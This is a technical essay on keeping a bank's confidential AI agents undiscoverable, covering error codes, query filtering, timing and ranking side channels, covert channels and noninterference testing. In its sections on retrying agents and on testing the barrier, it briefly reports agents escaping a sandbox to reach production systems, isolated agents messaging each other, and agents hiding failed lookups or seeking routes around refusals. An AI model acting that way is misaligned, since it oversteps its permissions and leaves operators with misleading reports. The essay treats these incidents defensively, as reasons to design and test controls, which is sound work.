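Amazon S3, AWS's file-storage service, can hide whether a file exists by answering 403 ("forbidden"). It stores files in "buckets", and permission to read a file is separate from permission to list the bucket. According to AWS's documentation, a caller who requests a missing file gets a 404 ("not found") if they may list the bucket and a 403 if they may not.

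| May the caller read the file? | May the caller list the bucket? | The file exists | The file is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 403 | 403 |
| No | Yes | 403 | 404 |
| Yes | No | The file | 403 |
| Yes | Yes | The file | 404 |

In the first row, S3 returns 403 whether or not the file exists, so it hides the file's existence as well as GitHub does with 404. In the second row, S3's answer depends on whether the file exists, but this reveals nothing new because a caller who can list the bucket can already see which files are in it.

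The responses for hidden and absent agents must have the same text as well as the same status code. If a directory returned 404 with the text "unknown agent" for an absent agent and 404 with "agent unavailable" for a hidden one, a trading agent could find the Norvik bid as easily as before. The bank must also make its components respond consistently. If the directory returns "not found" for deal-norvik, but the gateway returns "forbidden" for a message to it and "not found" for a message to a made-up name, the gateway still reveals that deal-norvik exists.

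### The case for refusing everything

Some programmers object to using "not found" to hide things. They argue that any answer about whether a thing exists violates the server's own policy, because the asker isn't entitled to that information. When the thing does exist, "not found" is also false. They would have the server return "forbidden" for both hidden and absent things, meaning that the asker may not know whether the thing exists.

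Answering "forbidden" is just as safe if the server does it consistently, as S3's first row shows. It is also more helpful to people who haven't logged in. Someone who follows a link to a private page needs to know that logging in might help, and "not found" suggests that the page is gone. Similarly, an agent whose credential has expired could conclude from a 404 that the translation agent no longer exists.

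A 404 response is accurate even when the server is hiding something that exists, because RFC 9110 defines the code to cover a server that won't disclose whether something exists. A2A's sample response, "The specified task ID does not exist or is not accessible", is also true whether the task is missing or hidden. A person or a model may still read only the words "not found" and take them literally.

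Until an agent has proved its identity, the bank's directory should return "authentication required" (code 401) for every name, so that an agent with an expired credential knows to renew it. Once the agent has done so, the directory should return "not found" for every name outside the agent's visible set.

A uniform "forbidden" at the second stage would be safe too, but it would mislead agents more often. A trading agent that misspelled "translation" would treat the error as a lack of permission, when it only needed to correct the spelling. RFC 9110 also allows a client to repeat a forbidden request with different credentials, and the bank doesn't want its agents to look for other credentials.

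### Refusing and lying

Database researchers have studied the same choice since the early 1980s, in a field now called controlled query evaluation. Some of the facts in a database are secret, and the system must answer a user's questions without letting the user work them out. It can refuse to answer or give a false answer, which the researchers call lying.

Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet (1983), in *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets*, investigated when a refusal itself reveals a secret. Suppose the bank's system truthfully answers "no" when a company isn't a target and refuses to answer when it is. A user who knows this rule can read every refusal as "yes". The paper proves that at least one rule for refusing is safe even when the user knows what the system is keeping secret.

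For a single yes-or-no question, a safe rule refuses whenever either answer would reveal something secret. The decision to refuse then doesn't depend on the true answer, so the user can't infer the answer from it. In the example with 200 companies, this rule would refuse all 200 questions, withholding 199 harmless answers to protect one.

Lying avoids those refusals, but the lies have to be consistent with one another and with what the user already knows. Suppose a trading agent has read in a newspaper that the bank is advising on a bid for either Norvik or Halden. It asks about each and gets "no" both times. The answers can't both be true, so the agent knows the system gives false answers, though it still can't tell which company is the target.

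Biskup and Bonatti (2001) compared the two methods in *Lying versus Refusal for Known Potential Secrets*, which assumes that the user knows which facts the system might be protecting. A system that lies has to protect each secret and also the statement that at least one of them is true. At the bank, it would have to answer "no" if asked whether there was a bid for either company. If the user already knows that there is a bid for at least one of them, the system has no consistent set of lies left and has to refuse.

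A uniform "not found" can be a refusal or a lie, depending on what the asker takes it to mean. If it means "no such agent exists", it is a lie whenever the agent is hidden, and the newspaper exposes it. If it means "no agent of that name that you may see", it is a refusal, and the directory can give it whether the agent is hidden or doesn't exist. Two such answers about Norvik and Halden then don't contradict anything. The bank should choose the second meaning and explain it in the directory's documentation, which every agent's developer can read. The explanation doesn't reveal any particular agent.

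### When silent filtering gives a wrong total

A lookup concerns one name, so an answer limited to what the asker may see is fairly easy to interpret. Limiting a total in the same way is more dangerous. In *Extending Query Rewriting Techniques for Fine-Grained Access Control*, Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004) distinguish two ways for a database to restrict a query. In the "Truman" model, named after the film about a man who doesn't know that his world is a stage set, the database changes the query to cover only the records the user may see, without telling the user. In the "non-Truman" model, the database runs the query unchanged if the user's permitted view is enough to answer it, and otherwise rejects it.

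Suppose the bank asks a trading agent to estimate how much memory the bank's 12 agents need in total. Each needs 20 gigabytes, so the right answer is 240. When the trading agent queries the directory, it silently leaves out the four advisory agents and returns a total of 160 gigabytes for the other eight. Nothing in the response shows that this is a third too low. If the bank orders servers based on that total, some of its agents won't have enough memory to run.

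Under the non-Truman model, the directory would reject a request for the total across the whole bank but accept one for the total across the agents the asker can see. The rejection doesn't leak anything if the directory bases the decision only on the wording of the query and the asker's permissions, because the response is then the same whether there are four hidden agents or none.

The bank could instead keep the silent filter and label every total "for the agents visible to you". The label has to appear even for askers who can see everything, or its presence would show that something was missing. This is probably enough for people, but an agent may drop the label when it passes the number on, so the rejection is safer for totals that somebody will act on.

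The bank can therefore treat different types of query differently. For a search or a lookup, it can silently filter the records, because the asker mostly needs agents it can use. For a count or a sum across the organisation, it should reject the query and let the asker request a narrower total.

### Harder debugging

A deliberately vague answer makes faults harder to find. 404 is already ambiguous, since it can mean that the server has no such address or that the address works but the item is missing. Liusvaara (2023) called confusing the two a serious flaw, on the mailing list of the group that maintains HTTP. Hiding forbidden items behind the same code adds a third meaning. A developer whose advisory agent can't find deal-norvik may then have the wrong address, the wrong name or a missing permission.

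The bank can help the developer without revealing more to the asker if its directory attaches a random reference number to every "not found" response and records the true reason under that number in a private log. The developer gives the number to an administrator, who looks up the reason. Every "not found" response needs a number, because a number that appeared only for hidden agents would reveal that they exist.

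But the help desk can then reveal what the directory concealed, for example by telling a trader "you need permission for that one". The administrator should first check whether the person asking is entitled to know about the agent. If not, the reply should be the same as for a name that doesn't exist. An administrator with access to the log is above the wall in any case.

### Agents that retry or improvise

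An agent can respond to a failed lookup in ways an ordinary program wouldn't. RFC 9110 says a 404 doesn't show whether the absence is temporary or permanent, so an agent could reasonably try again in an hour. It could also guess at other spellings, choose the agent with the most similar name, or do the work itself without mentioning that the lookup failed. Whoever reads the result then has no warning that it may be poor.

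Answering "forbidden" also has a risk, which is that the agent may look for a way around the refusal. MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a page in a widely used web developer reference, says that clients should expect the same error if they repeat the request unchanged. This may prevent pointless retries, but an agent could infer that a different request might work. It might look for another credential or ask the translation agent to pass on its message. AGNTCY recounts a security evaluation in which OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through an unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems while looking for anything that would help with their task. The incident doesn't show how agents react to particular error codes, but it is a good reason not to assume that an agent will accept a refusal.

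How often agents retry or improvise probably depends on the model and the wording of the response, so the bank should test several wordings on its own agents. One possibility is "No agent of that name is available to you. Do not retry. Choose from the agents you can list, or ask compliance for help." The text is the same for every failed lookup. It also gives the agent something useful to do, which should make it less likely to guess.

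If agents take up the offer, the compliance agent's replies must reveal no more than the directory's. A trading agent that asks compliance about deal-norvik should get the same reply as one that asks about a company with no deal. Compliance could acknowledge every request and say it will be in touch if it can help. The trading agent should describe the work it needs instead of naming an agent, since compliance can judge the request from that description.

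The wording works only on agents that follow it, so the directory also needs a limit on failed lookups. Mindgard recommends such a limit for MCP tasks. The directory should count lookups of hidden and absent agents the same way, or an agent could use the limit to tell which ones exist.

However, a limit on failed lookups can't replace identical answers. Suppose each agent may fail ten lookups a day. One trading agent would need at most 20 days to try all 200 companies, and the Norvik bid stays secret for 40 days. If the six trading agents shared the work, they could make 60 attempts a day and finish on the fourth day.

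### Misleading the people who should know

The most serious objection to "not found" is that it can mislead an agent that should have access. Suppose an administrator adds a fifth advisory agent but forgets to assign it to the advisory side. The agent looks up deal-norvik, gets "not found", and reports that nobody has modelled the bid. Its developers then build a second model, and the client may get two different valuations.

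The mistake would have been noticed within minutes if the lookup had returned "forbidden", but with "not found" it may last for weeks. The bank could prevent this mistake by refusing to start unassigned agents, and an administrator can catch others by reviewing agents whose failed lookups suddenly increase. The bank can't avoid such delays entirely, because any response that revealed the missing permission to the new agent would reveal the same thing to a trading agent.

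The mistake does much more harm if it affects compliance. If the compliance agent lost its access to advisory records and got "not found" for deal-norvik, it might conclude that there was no deal and approve a trader's purchase of Norvik shares. The bank should give compliance a way to detect the lost access. For example, it could register a dummy advisory agent and have compliance look it up before each decision. If that lookup fails, compliance should stop and call a person.

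### Keeping the true reasons

The directory can give every asker the same answer and still keep an accurate record for its operators. For each failed lookup, the log should contain the asker's identity, the name it asked for, the time, and whether the agent was hidden or absent.

A2A advises servers to log authorisation denials and suspicious requests. A bank that logged only the denials would miss most of an attack. When the trading agent tries its 200 names, 199 don't exist, so the directory denies access only once, and that single entry looks like an honest mistake. If the bank also logged lookups of names that don't exist, the log would show one agent asking for 200 companies in alphabetical order, which is hard to explain as a mistake.

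The entries marked "hidden" make the log as sensitive as a watch list, so the bank should let only a few people above the wall read it. It should also keep the reasons for failed lookups out of ordinary error reports, which developers on both sides can often see. The bank could store the names separately from the counts, because most administrators need to know only that a trading agent failed 200 lookups in 20 seconds. Compliance can look up the names if it investigates.

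### When "forbidden" is the right answer

Hiding an agent's existence is pointless if the asker already knows of it. Suppose the bank lists the compliance agent in the directory but lets only certain agents start a conversation with it. An agent that can see the listing but isn't allowed to message the compliance agent should get "forbidden" if it tries. "Not found" would contradict the listing and might lead the sender to conclude that the compliance agent had stopped working.

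"Forbidden" is a safe answer when the permission doesn't depend on any particular name. If the bank bars an agent from using the directory at all, for example, the directory can refuse every lookup without checking whether the name exists. The agent's developer then knows to ask for access to the directory.

A restricted list also works by open refusal, whereas a watch list depends on silence.

Expired permission is a harder case, but "not found" is the better answer. A trading agent that helped with the Norvik bid knew about deal-norvik while it was across the wall, but the bank should have erased its memory of the task when it returned. Answering "your permission has expired" would restore part of that memory. It would also confirm the deal to anybody who had stolen the agent's credential.

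If the bank can't tell whether an asker already knows that an agent exists, it should assume the asker doesn't and answer "not found". A needless "not found" causes some confusion, which an administrator can clear up later, but a needless "forbidden" reveals that the agent exists, and nobody can undo that.

### A lookup procedure

The following pseudocode puts these rules in order. Lines that begin with # are explanations.

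```
function lookup(credential, name):

    asker = identify(credential)
    if asker is unknown:
        return AUTHENTICATION_REQUIRED      # same for every name

    if asker may not use lookup:
        return FORBIDDEN                    # same for every name

    if asker has too many recent failures:
        return TOO_MANY_REQUESTS            # hidden and absent count alike

    record = find name among the agents visible to asker
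    if record exists:
        return the fields that asker may read

    reference = new random number
    add (reference, asker, name, time) to the private queue
    return NOT_FOUND with the fixed text and reference

function explain_failures():                # runs separately, later

    for each entry in the private queue:
        if name was in the full directory at that time:
            write "hidden" to the private log
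        else:
            write "absent" to the private log
```

The directory makes its first three checks without looking at any agent's record, so none of them can reveal whether the name exists. It then searches only the agents visible to the asker. A hidden agent and an absent one are both missing from that set, so the code that writes the response receives the same result for both. A later change to the error messages therefore can't accidentally give different text for the two.

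A separate program works out the true reason afterwards. It needs access to the full directory, but it can't send anything to the asker. Keeping it separate also prevents the extra search from affecting the response time.

| Asker | Name | Response | Private log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent | deal-norvik | Not found | Hidden |
| Trading agent | deal-halden | Not found | Absent |
| Trading agent | translation | The agent's record | No entry |
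| Advisory agent | deal-norvik | The agent's record | No entry |
| Unidentified asker | deal-norvik | Authentication required | No entry |

The gateway should call the same lookup function before it delivers a message. If the lookup fails, the gateway returns that response unchanged. If it succeeds but the contact policy doesn't allow the message, the gateway returns "forbidden", since the sender can already see the agent. A trading agent that sends a message to deal-norvik then gets the same response as one that looks it up.

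## What can still reveal a hidden agent, and how can that be tested?

A directory that returns "not found" for both hidden and absent agents prevents the most obvious leak of a hidden agent's existence. But a trading agent can still compare other features of the two responses, such as how long each took, and look for traces of deal-norvik outside the directory.

### Response time

*Queuing for Secrets* (2026) describes remote timing attacks, in which an attacker uses response times to infer something about a server's computations. In its example, a website takes longer to produce a valid profile page than an error page. A directory can have a similar flaw. Suppose it searches all 12 records for a name and checks permissions only if it finds a match. Looking up deal-norvik, which exists, then takes slightly longer than looking up deal-halden, which doesn't, because only the first lookup includes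 a permission check.

Attackers can measure very small differences in response time. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) cites Kettle's demonstration that attacks on websites could distinguish delays of 200 microseconds. Random network delays usually obscure such differences. *Hidden Web Caches Discovery* (2024) explains how an attacker can avoid this problem by sending two requests in one packet and observing which one the server finishes first. The network delays both requests equally, so only the variation inside the server remains.

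The bank can avoid the flaw by searching only the agents visible to the asker. It could also hold every "not found" response until, say, 50 milliseconds after the request arrived, as long as the directory nearly always finishes sooner. A random delay is less effective because an attacker can average it out over many lookups. If the delay doubles the variation in response times, the attacker needs four times as many lookups.

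### Counts, page tokens and error details

A2A lets a client list tasks in pages of up to 100, and each response includes a total. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the server to return only tasks that the client may see, but it defines the total as the number available "before pagination" without repeating that limit. A server that counts tasks before filtering them might return 8 in all but give a total of 12, revealing that 4 are hidden. A directory with the same mistake would reveal the existence of the four advisory agents.

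The page token can also reveal a hidden agent. If the server divides the list into pages before filtering it, a client may receive an empty page with a token for another page, and can infer that the server removed something. A client that has seen only five records can infer the same from a token that contains a position in the full list, such as "start at record 9". The server should filter the list before counting the results and dividing them into pages, and it should encrypt the token.

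Some error messages depend on the target's abilities. For example, A2A has separate errors for agents that don't support streaming or a particular content type. If the gateway lets deal-norvik check a message before the gateway applies the contact policy, a trading agent that sends an image might get "content type not supported", which reveals that an agent received the message. The gateway should check the sender's permission before it forwards anything.

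### Rate limits and cached cards

A rate limit on messages to a hidden agent can also reveal that the agent exists. Suppose each agent may receive 100 messages an hour, and the gateway checks this limit before the sender's permission. Once the advisory agents have sent deal-norvik 100 messages in an hour, a trading agent that messages it gets "too many requests" instead of "not found". The gateway should count messages against the sender's limit first, and apply the target's limit only to senders that may contact the target.

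A cache can undo the directory's filtering. If an advisory agent fetches deal-norvik's card and a cache stores it by address alone, the cache may return the card to a trading agent that requests the same address. The bank should keep lookup responses out of shared caches or store them separately for each asker.

Old copies of an agent's card can also reveal it. If the bank hides an agent whose card used to be public, other organisations may still have the card. Hiding the directory entry won't remove those copies, so the bank should give the agent a new name and address.

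### Search rankings

When a search system filters results only after ranking them, hidden records can slightly affect the scores of visible ones. Büttcher and Clarke (2005), in *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments*, showed that a user can exploit this effect to count hidden files containing a particular word. They reported that Apple's Spotlight filtered results this way, but they didn't know its ranking formula and could only conjecture that their attack would work on it.

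They attacked a common formula called Okapi BM25, which gives each word the weight

w = log(N / n),

where N is the number of files and n is the number that contain the word. Both numbers include hidden files. The attacker creates two files that contain one random word and a third that contains another. The first word's weight is log(N/2) and the second's is log(N), so the attacker can calculate N from the files' scores. The attacker then creates a file containing the word of interest and calculates n from its score.

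A trading agent that can publish agent cards could do the same. Suppose a directory holds 1,000 cards and the agent's own card mentions Norvik. The word's weight, using base-2 logarithms, is 9.97 if no other card mentions it and 8.97 if one hidden card does. The hidden card therefore lowers the score by a tenth, which is easy to detect. The agent could repeat this test for each of the 200 companies. Büttcher and Clarke describe an industrial spy who uses this method to find out which chemicals a company is working with.

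Even if the scores are hidden, the agent can still detect a hidden card from the order of the results. It could publish one card containing only "Norvik" and another containing only a made-up word, then search for both words. If no other card mentions Norvik, the two cards tie. If a hidden card does, the made-up word is rarer, and the card containing it always ranks first. With a more elaborate version of this comparison, Büttcher and Clarke could tell that a word appeared in between 10,990 and 11,111 files, when the actual number was 11,000. If the system also ranks results for exact phrases, an attacker who knows a few words of a hidden file can test every possible next word and recover the rest of the text.

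Their solution was to filter before ranking. In a test on 528,155 documents, this made searches 54% to 74% slower for a user who could see everything, but 18% to 36% faster for a user who could see a tenth of the files, because the system had fewer to rank. The bank has only 12 agents, so it doesn't need to filter after ranking to save time.

### Domain names and certificates

The web domain that holds an agent's A2A card can reveal the agent. If deal-norvik has the address deal-norvik.bank.example, anyone who can query the bank's name server can check whether that address exists. If the bank gets a certificate for the address from a public authority, the authority will normally record the full name in public logs. Nobody can delete a log entry, so the name stays public.

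The bank could use certificates from its own private authority and a name server that gives each side only its own agents' addresses. A wildcard certificate for *.bank.example would keep the agents' names out of public certificate logs, but it wouldn't stop anyone from querying the name server. The simplest arrangement is probably to put all the agents behind one address and name the intended agent inside the encrypted request.

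### When a name is already taken

A trading agent can also test for a hidden agent by trying to register one with the same name. If it tries deal-norvik and gets "already exists", it has found the takeover target. It might have to register up to 199 unwanted agents first, but it could delete each one before trying the next name.

Designers of military databases faced this problem in the 1980s, when they stored records with different secrecy levels in one table. Jajodia and Sandhu (1991), in *Enforcing Primary Key Requirements in Multilevel Relations*, give the example of a table of starships in which each name should appear only once. A secret record shows that Voyager is spying on Mars. A user who can't see this record tries to add a starship named Voyager that is exploring Talos. If the database refuses, the user learns that a hidden Voyager exists. If it overwrites the secret record, the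 user learns nothing, but the secret data is lost.

The designers solved this by keeping both records and giving each its own secrecy level, a method they called polyinstantiation. A user without clearance sees one Voyager, while a user with clearance sees two. The method can also store cover stories. Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues (1996), in *NCSC Technical Report*, describe a flight whose cargo appears as weather balloon debris to most staff and as alien spacecraft debris to those with top-secret clearance.

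This confuses the users with clearance. In another of Blaustein and colleagues' examples, a secret military ship and an ordinary supply ship are both called Defiant, because whoever named the second didn't know about the first. The Enterprise has three records, one of which an operator entered at the wrong secrecy level. When enemies attack, someone has to work out which ships are really nearby, but the table doesn't show which records are true, which are cover stories and which are mistakes. In one early design, changing a ship's mission and destination left four records, one for each combination of old and new values, and somebody had to delete the false ones. Polyinstantiation could also slow down queries and break applications that relied on unique names.

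At the bank, the confusion could expose the bid. If a trading agent could register a second deal-norvik, compliance would see two agents with that name and might send a confidential question to the wrong one. An attacker could register the name to cause this mistake.

Separate namespaces avoid the problem. If the advisory side's names begin with "advisory/" and the trading side's with "trading/", then trading/deal-norvik can't collide with advisory/deal-norvik, and compliance can tell them apart. The directory must refuse any trading agent's attempt to register a name under "advisory/", whether or not the name is taken. Jajodia and Sandhu suggested a similar scheme with numbers, in which unclassified ships would get 1 to 1,000, confidential ships 1,001 to 2,000, and so on.

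The bank could instead let different agents have the same name and give each a long random identifier. Consecutive numbers would reveal hidden agents, because a trading agent that registers one agent as number 41 and its next as number 43 knows that somebody else registered number 42. Mindgard also advises against identifiers that contain the network address of the machine that created them. At the bank, that address could show which side an agent belongs to.

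The bank should check other places where names must be unique, such as login accounts and storage folders. If both sides create accounts in one identity system, a trading agent that tries a name already used on the other side may get an "already exists" error, even though the directory keeps the names apart.

### What the translation agent may reveal

A shared agent can still reveal information it holds when the directory is filtered. If the translation agent retains the advisory side's contracts, it might suggest "the wording we used for Norvik" to a trading agent. It could do this without being hostile, by reusing earlier translations to keep its wording consistent.

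A refusal can also leak information. Under Brewer and Nash's rule, a translation agent that has read Norvik's confidential documents must refuse Halden's. If it refuses a Halden document from a trading agent, the trading agent can infer that the translation agent has worked on Norvik, because Norvik is Halden's only competitor among the bank's clients. Starting a fresh session for each client, with no stored memory, prevents both leaks.

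### Why sharing leaves a signal

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could give private data to somebody else's program and be sure that the program didn't leak it. The program might store the data and return it when its owner next used the program. It might also write the data to a file, send it in a message, or encode it in the bill for its services.

The leaks that are hardest to stop use things nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can vary how much work it gives the computer, and another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed. Lampson argued that a suitable code could make this signal reliable, though perhaps very slow, as long as the first program had any effect on speed at all.

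Any resource that both sides of the bank use can carry a signal. If an advisory agent sends the translation agent a long contract, a trading agent's request may have to wait. The delay usually reveals only that somebody is busy. But if an attacker controlled an agent on each side, the two could communicate through delays in the queue. Eight yes-or-no signals can identify one of 200 companies, since 2⁸ = 256. If the advisory agent sent one signal an hour, with a long job for "yes" and no job for "no", the trading agent would have the company's name in eight hours.

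Lampson's simplest solution was to forbid the program to keep any memory between uses or to call any other program. He considered the ban on calls impractical, so he proposed allowing calls to programs that the customer trusted or that were under the same restrictions. Under this rule, the translation agent could use an outside dictionary or memory store only if it met one of those conditions.

To block signals such as changes in speed, Lampson proposed that the customer decide in advance how much of each resource the program would appear to use, and that the system enforce that pattern. The bank could do something similar by running a copy of the translation agent for each side and giving each copy a fixed share of computing power, whether or not it needed that much. Lampson warned that enforcement could take a lot of resources and suggested limiting the signal's speed as a less demanding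 alternative. A limit of one bit an hour would protect a one-megabyte document, which would take more than 900 years to send, but it wouldn't protect the name of a takeover target, which is far shorter.

### Comparing two systems

The bank shouldn't assume that its barrier works as designed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

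To test the barrier, the bank can build two copies of its system that are identical except that only one contains the hidden agent, deal-norvik. It sends both copies the same requests from a trading agent and compares everything the trading agent observes. Any difference beyond the system's normal variation reveals the hidden agent.

The test has to compare the system with and without deal-norvik because a response isn't a leak by itself. "Not found" is safe for deal-norvik only if both systems return it. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the general point that a designer can't define security just by banning certain behaviours.

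The test is a practical version of noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined for computer systems. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let w be a sequence of commands from all users, and let p(w) be the same sequence without the first group's commands. For each user u in the second group, noninterference requires

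what u sees after w = what u sees after p(w)

for every possible sequence w. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, a file doesn't exist at the start. If other users' commands to create, change or delete it don't interfere with u, then u always gets the answer that the file doesn't exist, whatever the others have done. The bank wants the same result for deal-norvik, with a trading agent as u. The copy with deal-norvik runs w, and the other runs p(w).

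*Proof of Separability* (Rushby, 1982) set a similar standard for shared computers. Each user should see behaviour indistinguishable from that of a machine dedicated to them. To apply this standard, the bank would compare its system with one that had no advisory side.

The bank can't apply noninterference strictly to everything, because compliance has to know about the bid and may tell a trader to stop buying Norvik shares. The reading note *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies* (2019) describes a 1992 report that extended Goguen and Meseguer's idea to policies of this kind, where information may pass from one party to another only through a third. In the test, the bank could replay the same recorded replies from compliance and translation in both copies. Any remaining difference would have come from somewhere other than these shared agents, which the bank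 could test separately.

The bank should test its finished software as well as the design. Sandhu and Jajodia (1991) point out that quirks in the software can introduce leaks of this kind even if the database's design has none.

During the test, advisory agents should use deal-norvik, since an idle agent may leave fewer traces. The trading agent should look up names, search, read every page of results, try to register deal-norvik, send it messages and exhaust its rate limits. The tester records the codes, text, headers, totals and response times. Some details, such as random reference numbers, change every time, so the tester should first compare two identical copies to learn how much variation is normal.

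### How many lookups does a timing test need?

Suppose a lookup of deal-norvik takes 0.2 milliseconds longer on average in the copy that contains it, and response times have a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds. A single lookup can't show this difference, so the tester compares the averages of n lookups in each copy. The difference between the averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/n) milliseconds. The tester reports a leak if the copy with deal-norvik is slower by more than 0.1 milliseconds, halfway between zero and the true difference.

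| Lookups in each copy | Standard error | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.100 ms | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 3,200 | 0.050 ms | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 7,200 | 0.033 ms | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At ten lookups a second, 3,200 lookups take just over five minutes. The tester should alternate between the copies so that a busy period affects both. The percentages assume that the lookups are independent and that a few very slow responses don't distort the averages. If slow responses do distort them, the tester could compare medians.

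Finding no difference doesn't rule out a smaller leak. Detecting a leak of 0.02 milliseconds with the same error rates would take 100 times as many lookups, or 320,000 in each copy. A tester who compares 50 features of the responses, each with a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, should also expect about one false alarm, and so should repeat the test for any feature that seems to differ.

An attacker could use the same method. A trading agent would need 7,200 lookups for each of the 200 companies, or 1.44 million in total, which would take 40 hours at ten a second. If each of the six trading agents were allowed only ten failed lookups a day, the search would take them together more than 60 years.

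Limiting lookups works less well if the attacker sends requests in pairs. Suppose pairing removes the network's delays, so that only the server's processing time varies, with a standard deviation of 0.2 milliseconds. When a trading agent pairs deal-norvik with a made-up name, the response for deal-norvik comes second about 76% of the time if deal-norvik exists, compared with 50% if it doesn't. About 60 pairs, or 120 failed lookups, would then be enough to determine whether it exists with an error rate of about 2%. The six agents would still need more than a year to check all 200 companies, but they could confirm a suspicion about Norvik in two days. The bank therefore has to remove the difference in response time as well as limit lookups.

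### What the test can't cover

Goguen and Meseguer's definition doesn't cover information that users get outside the system or secrets they infer from information they are allowed to see. A trader who notices that the shipping specialist has gone quiet may guess, without sending any request, that there is a deal. Certificate logs are also outside the two copies, so the bank should search them for its agents' names.

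Noninterference must hold for every possible sequence of commands, but tests can try only some of them. For example, a leak might appear only when a trading agent registers a name, deletes it and then searches for it. Randomly generated sequences would help find cases that the testers didn't think of.

Language models make rare leaks particularly hard to find because their replies to the same request vary. If the translation agent mentions Norvik in one of every 1,000 jobs, a test of 3,000 jobs has a 5% chance of missing it. Searching the replies for "Norvik" isn't enough, because the agent might also reveal the secret without using the name.

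A software update can introduce a new leak, so the bank should repeat the test after every change to the directory, the gateway or the shared agents. It should also test under realistic traffic, because a queue may leak information only when the advisory side is busy, and a test run with no other users would miss it.
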